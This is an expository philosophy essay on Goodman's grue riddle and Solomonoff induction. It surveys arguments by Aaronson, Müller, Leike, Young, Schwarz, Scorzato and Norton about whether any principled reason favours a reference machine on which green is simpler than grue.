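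Two approximations can have different blind spots, in which case the Blackwell–Dubins theorem no longer guarantees agreement. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something the other rules out, the first prior must also give positive probability to the two moving towards *maximal* disagreement as they see the same evidence. We could admit only approximations that share their blind spots, but that would exclude some computable patterns before we see any data, which Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid. Its defenders therefore have to choose between uncomputable priors, which converge but cannot guide anyone, and computable ones, which may disagree for ever.

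A defender could answer that the approximation is only a tool for reporting probabilities, and that the observer's real prior is the uncomputable one. Neth doubts that any physical reasoner could have an uncomputable prior.

For emeralds, the dilemma is less serious than it sounds. Any prior that gives the green hypothesis some positive probability w has a total error of at most ln(1/w) on green emeralds, whether or not the prior is computable. Two approximations that both include the green hypothesis will therefore end up agreeing if the emeralds stay green. But an approximation need not include it. Sterkenburg observes that any computable method counts as a finite approximation to the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine, because one can design the machine so that a limited search finds only that method. This applies even to a method that always predicts that the next emerald will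 be blue.

### Aaronson on constants and growth

Scott Aaronson draws a more favourable lesson from the invariance theorem. He separates the question of how fast descriptions grow as the learning problem gets larger from the question of how much constant overhead the language adds. A language with "grue" and "bleen" but no words for green and blue might make descriptions ten times as long. If the language allows definitions, its speakers can define green and blue once and then use the new words, which adds only a fixed length. In either case, the change of vocabulary does not turn slow growth into exponential growth, though a difference in expressive power can, for instance if one language allows statements about "all" and "some" and the other does not.

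Aaronson therefore calls grue a "small-n effect", where n stands for the size of the problem. The choice of basic words should matter little to a large scientific theory, because a user of V with thousands of things to describe could include the 30-bit translator once and then write every program as if for U. But predicting the next emerald is a small problem, in which the translator's length is as large as the whole difference between the hypotheses. Aaronson grants that the choice between green and grue as basic terms could matter here, and he does not think that computational complexity solves the riddle. In his view, the remaining question is why green goes with "the grain of the world" and grue against it. He thinks this question is more about the world than about human concepts, and he does not expect a purely linguistic analysis to answer it.

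## Is there a reason to prefer a language in which green is simple?

U and V make the same predictions for every emerald up to the switch point and different predictions for the next one, so anyone who prefers U needs a reason other than that U predicts green. Hutter's 2009 list of open problems includes both grue and the task of finding "natural" universal machines. He places grue among several problems for which he thought he had good arguments, though they would probably not yet convince other scientists. He calls finding natural machines the most important of the open problems and probably the hardest. He suggests starting modestly, by writing down properties that a good machine should have and showing that at least one machine has them all. To help with grue, these properties would have to include one that U has and V lacks.

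### Machines that emulate one another

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, looked for such a property in how easily machines emulate one another. His example is a machine rigged to favor a string produced by a million coin tosses. It prints that string whenever its program starts with 0, and if the program starts with 1, it runs the rest on an ordinary universal machine. The rigged machine gives the string a probability above one half, while the ordinary one gives it about 2^(−1,000,000). The rigged machine needs only one extra bit to emulate the ordinary one, but the ordinary one needs about a million to emulate the rigged one. Müller hoped that unnatural machines would in general be the ones that are hard to emulate.

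Müller turned this idea into a random walk. After a universal machine reads the first bit of its program, it treats the remaining bits as some other machine would treat a whole program. Müller follows only the bits that lead to another universal machine, and tosses a coin when both do. Repeating this step gives a walk from machine to machine. If the fraction of time the walk spent at each machine converged in the long run, that fraction could serve as the machine's natural weight. We could then use these weights to average the Solomonoff priors of all machines, without having to choose one machine.

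Müller proved that no such settled shares (a "stationary distribution") exist for the set of all universal machines. His proof constructs an endless chain of machines. From machine number i in the chain, the walk moves on to machine i + 1 unless the next i bits are all zeros, in which case it goes back to an ordinary machine. The probability of never leaving the chain is therefore at least

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × ... ≈ 0.29

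A walk that can disappear down a chain like this never settles, and every machine's long-run share is zero.

Some smaller sets of machines have a stationary distribution, but they don't help with grue either. Let σ be the operation of inverting every bit after place t, so that V is U followed by σ. Suppose a set has a stationary distribution and applying σ to any machine in the set always gives a machine in the set. One of Müller's theorems shows that U and V then have equal weight. Any string is also as probable as its inverted version, so t + 1 greens are exactly as probable as t greens and a blue. If applying σ sometimes gives a machine outside the set, another theorem shows that the mirror-image set also has a stationary distribution, and it favours blue to whatever degree the original set favours green.

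The emulation test could not have separated U from V in any case, because each takes about 30 bits to emulate the other. Müller interprets operations like σ as renaming the objects that the strings describe. His example is a box of gas, whose state we can encode in many ways, such as listing the particles' positions before or after their velocities. Recoding the emeralds is the same kind of renaming. He thinks every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail because of this ambiguity. His theorems cover only his own method, but anyone proposing a different method would still have to explain why one way of naming things is better than another.

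### Short translators and averages

A simpler proposal is to accept only machines with a short translator to some reference machine, perhaps in both directions. This would limit how much a machine's designer could hide in its rules. Leike (2016) objects in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. U and V each look contrived when the other is the reference.

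Another weakness of the proposal is that V's translator is only 30 bits long. Translators between real programming languages are usually thousands of bits long, so a limit high enough to admit those languages would also admit V. Leike calculates translator lengths for three machines that he built to make a learning agent misbehave, and one of them needs no extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. He suggests that such machines can guide the search for natural ones by showing what to exclude. Applying this to grue would be circular, because the only reason to exclude V is that it predicts blue.

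Another way to avoid choosing is to use every universal machine at once. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, gives each universal machine a weight and averages their Solomonoff priors:

P(x) = sum of w(U) × M_U(x), over all universal machines U

Young calls the set of weights a hyperprior and proves that these averages form the same class as the ordinary Solomonoff priors. V's prior is therefore one of the averages, so some hyperprior reproduces V's prediction of blue. As Young acknowledges, the average depends on the choice of hyperprior, just as a Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of machine.

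Equal weights may look like the fair choice. Suppose we give one half each to U and V. Both machines give a run of t greens the same probability, so after t greens the weights are still one half each. Since V expects blue exactly as strongly as U expects green, the average is

P(blue | t greens) = ½ M_U(blue | t greens) + ½ M_U(green | t greens)

The formula for green is the same with the two terms swapped, so green and blue are equally probable under the average. An observer who gives the two machines equal weight therefore learns nothing from a million green emeralds about whether emerald t + 1 is green or blue.

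### A language that fits the world

If there is no mathematical reason to prefer U to V, the reason might lie in the world. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends this view in *Simplicity and indifference*. For any theory, there is a language that can express it in a single letter, so he thinks either the rational prior depends on one's language or there is a privileged language in which to measure simplicity. He finds the second option more daunting but thinks it is clearly right.

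Schwarz is tempted to say that the basic terms of this language should stand for what the American philosopher David Lewis called perfectly natural properties. Lewis held that a small number of properties, such as mass and charge, mark real similarities between things. Green is probably not one of them, and defining it in this language would take some work. But a definition of "grue" would need that definition, a similar one for blue, and a date, so it would still be longer. Schwarz is not sure that Lewis's properties are the right choice, and does not offer another.

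He adds that this problem is not specific to Solomonoff induction. Most people think it is unreasonable to conclude that all emeralds are grue, and that its unreasonableness doesn't merely reflect their language or psychology. If they are right, something objective must favour green, and any theory of induction on which this is true has to explain what it is. This is a fair defence of Solomonoff induction against rival theories, but it means that the preference for green comes from the privileged language rather than from simplicity. The defence also leaves open how we could find out which properties are natural, since we seem to learn this from physics, which relies on induction.

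*Bayes Slays Goodman's Grue* tries to identify what is special about green without a theory of natural properties. According to the post, people can use the same physical test for green before and after the switch date, but the test for grue has to change. The author compares emeralds to balls that land on a table to the right or left of an invisible line. If most balls have landed on the right, we expect more to do so because the line stays where it is. But the post assumes that the line stays where it is, and whether it does corresponds to the question Goodman asked. The post even allows that the process that makes emeralds might change at the switch date. The author describes the post as more of a brainstorm than a final solution.

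In the comments, one reader asks which programming language we should use to compare green and grue, and another proposes starting from the physics of photons. Green photons have an energy of about 2.3 electronvolts and blue ones about 2.75, and someone who had forgotten every colour word could still tell them apart. A perceptual system for grue would need two ways of assigning names to energies and a clock to switch between them.

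This is a good account of human eyes, but Goodman's reply applies to its terms as well. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, points out that the word "same" has a grue counterpart too. People who start from grue can say that an emerald changes if it is green both before and after the date, and that the ordinary test for green changes at the date. To answer them, we have to appeal to something they have not yet redescribed.

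A word like "grue" would be useful in some worlds. Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post "Green Emeralds, Grue Diamonds" imagines a planet with several green suns that are always in the sky and a blue sun that rises and sets. A diamond there looks blue while the blue sun is up and green the rest of the time, so the inhabitants benefit from having a short word for that pattern. However, they have seen diamonds change colour many times, whereas Goodman's switch happens once, in the future, so nobody has yet been able to find out whether his word is useful in our world.

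### Can anyone measure grue directly?

Luigi Scorzato's *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* has the most detailed proposal for tying simplicity to the world. Scorzato thinks Kolmogorov complexity can't be a guide to what to believe, because it depends on the choice of language. In his extreme example, the symbol Ξ stands for everything a theory says, arranged so that the theory is true when Ξ is zero. The whole theory can then be written as "Ξ = 0", however complicated it was before.

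Scorzato's remedy is to take a theory's shortest formulation in any language, counting only formulations that preserve the theory's measurements as well as its logic. Each theory must list some quantities that people can measure directly and define all its other measurable quantities from those. He requires a direct measurement to give a single value with one unbroken range of error around it. A thermometer may read 20 degrees, give or take one, but a single reading can't mean "either about 20 or about 30".

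Suppose someone examines a new emerald very close to the switch date. The colour reading is green and the clock is accurate to within a few seconds, so the result is one small region on a chart of colour against time. In the vocabulary of grue and bleen, the emerald is grue if the observation came just before the date and bleen if it came just after. The result is then two separate regions, which Scorzato's rule forbids for a direct measurement. One large region could cover both, but it would make the measurement less accurate. A theory stated in terms of grue therefore has to define grue from colour and time, which makes the theory longer.

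The trouble continues after the date. If a box of green emeralds has no record of when anyone first saw them, everyone can see that they are green, but nobody can say which are grue. Scorzato makes the same point with a satirical conspiracy theory in which the German city of Bielefeld does not exist and everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. If "Ξ-people" means everyone except people who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, then "Ξ-people rarely lie" is as short as "people rarely lie". But anyone who adopts the new word throughout science has to find out, for every survey ever taken, which respondents say they have lived there.

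This is a real practical difference between green and grue, but it depends on which measurements count as direct. Scorzato grants that the line between direct and derived measurements is largely conventional. Someone could seal a colour sensor and a clock in a box that displays only "grue" or "bleen", and call its readings direct. Close to the switch date, translating those readings into green and blue would split *their* region of error in two. Scorzato can reply that the box contains an ordinary colour sensor. But the claim that ordinary sensors will respond to light after the date as they did before it is a prediction of the kind Goodman questioned.

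Scorzato would not regard this as a failure. He thinks it is a mistake to require a solution of the new riddle to show that its predictions are likely to succeed, since that was Hume's problem. He wants a general rule that describes which theories scientists accept, and he invites critics to look for a case where it conflicts with a clear scientific consensus. If the rule passes this test, it describes how scientists rule out grue. But someone who wonders whether the next emerald will be blue still needs a reason to think that the scientists' practice will keep working.

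### Putting everything we know before the emeralds

Real observers know a great deal besides the colours of past emeralds. Rathmanner and Hutter propose to put all of this knowledge before the emerald data, as a long string k that encodes what we know about physics, chemistry, other gems and so on. The question becomes how probable it is that the next emerald is blue, given k and t green emeralds.

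According to Norton, such knowledge should help because gems of the same type generally share their physical properties, including colour, while no similar generalisation holds for properties like grue. This fact about gems supports the inference from some green emeralds to all, and it gives a reason to treat green and grue differently that their definitions do not provide. Norton would support the claim about gems with further inductions in gemology and chemistry.

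The effect can be large under Young's hyperprior. Suppose the observer again starts with equal weights for U and V, and has already seen a long sequence of sapphires that stayed blue well past place t. If 0 stands for the colour of the first stone, this sequence is also all zeros. The shortest programs alone give it a probability of 2^(−20) under U and 2^(−50) under V. One such sequence therefore moves the odds from even to about a billion to one in favour of U, and the observer will expect emerald t + 1 to be green.

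The calculation works because the sapphires have passed place t. If the switch point is a calendar date in the future, no sequence of any kind has passed it. We can then join k and all the emeralds seen so far into one string, and define V* as a machine that inverts every bit after that string ends. The argument about V does not depend on the first t bits describing emeralds, so it also applies to V*. V* gives everything observed so far the same probability as U does, and then makes the opposite prediction. Adding more knowledge to k does not help, because someone can always propose a machine with a later switch.

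V* is a stranger machine than V because it inverts the records of everything anyone will observe, not only the colours of emeralds. It looks like a restatement of all of science in grue terms. Norton argues that if every fact in the ordinary description has a counterpart in such a restatement, no fact that science can express distinguishes the two. We should then presume that they describe the same world, just as measurements in inches and centimetres describe the same lengths. Anyone who insists that they differ has to appeal to a difference that nobody can state. So it does no harm if the evidence supports both equally.

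Norton could not find a simple way to extend Goodman's swap of green and blue to all of physics, so he uses another transformation, in which all lengths and times double and all masses halve at the switch date. The frequency of light from an emerald would drop from 550 terahertz (green) to 275 terahertz (infrared). Nobody could detect the drop, because every clock, prism and eye would change too, and the speed of light and Planck's constant would keep their numerical values. The example works only if we ignore gravity, because the measured gravitational constant would become four times as large. This suggests that it is hard to restate a whole science without introducing a detectable difference.

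Norton's argument defeats a sceptic who only renames things. If the meanings of 0 and 1 also swap at the point where V* starts inverting, the two inversions cancel, and the user of V* expects the same green emerald as everyone else. But a sceptic can use V* without changing what 0 and 1 mean. That sceptic expects the next emerald to look blue to ordinary observers. Looking at the emerald would settle the disagreement, so the two views are not different descriptions of the same facts.

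Norton treats this remaining dispute as part of the older problem of induction, that any pattern can continue in more than one way. His solution is that there are no universal rules of induction, and that each inference depends on facts about its subject. If he is right, facts about gems justify expecting green, and a universal prior based on program length is unnecessary.

### The machine as a statement of assumptions

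The remaining possibility is that no principle determines which reference machine to use. Solomonoff came to accept this. For a long time he regarded the dependence on a reference machine as a serious flaw and looked for a way to remove it, but late in life he decided that he no longer wanted to. He argued that nobody can predict anything without some information from before the data, and that a reasoner puts that information into the prior by choosing the machine.

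On this view, using U amounts to assuming that nothing special happens at place t, and using V amounts to assuming that something does. The theorems hold for both users, and each can work out from them what to expect. The view is consistent with everything Müller and Young proved, and it explains why their methods could not find a natural machine.

A subjectivist must also give up Li and Vitányi's claim that program length makes Occam's razor objective. On this view, someone who uses V has made no mistake in reasoning, so the subjectivist can disagree with that person's prediction but cannot call it irrational. Not everyone who favours Solomonoff induction treats Solomonoff's answer as final. The writer Wei Dai included whether complexity is subjective in a list of open problems about the theory on LessWrong.

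A bad choice of language does more harm to a reasoner who also has to act. An observer who only watches emeralds will see emerald t + 1 whatever they expected, and can then correct the error. Leike shows that with a badly chosen machine, an agent that chooses its own actions may never make the observation that would correct it, because it expects exploring to end in disaster. He concludes that the theory of intelligence built on Solomonoff's prior is relative to the choice of prior.

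Solomonoff's defence also fits some kinds of information better than others. If we know from experience that gems keep their colours, we can put this into k as data, so we do not have to build it into the machine. We only have to build in what we assume before any experience, including the assumption that the future will not be an inverted version of the past. Calling such assumptions "information" suggests that we found them out, but we could not have learned them from any observation.

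Schwarz thinks the subjectivist view concedes too much, because he holds that expecting grue emeralds is unreasonable whatever one's language or psychology. A subjectivist has to deny this and say that we expect green emeralds because of the assumptions we happen to start with.
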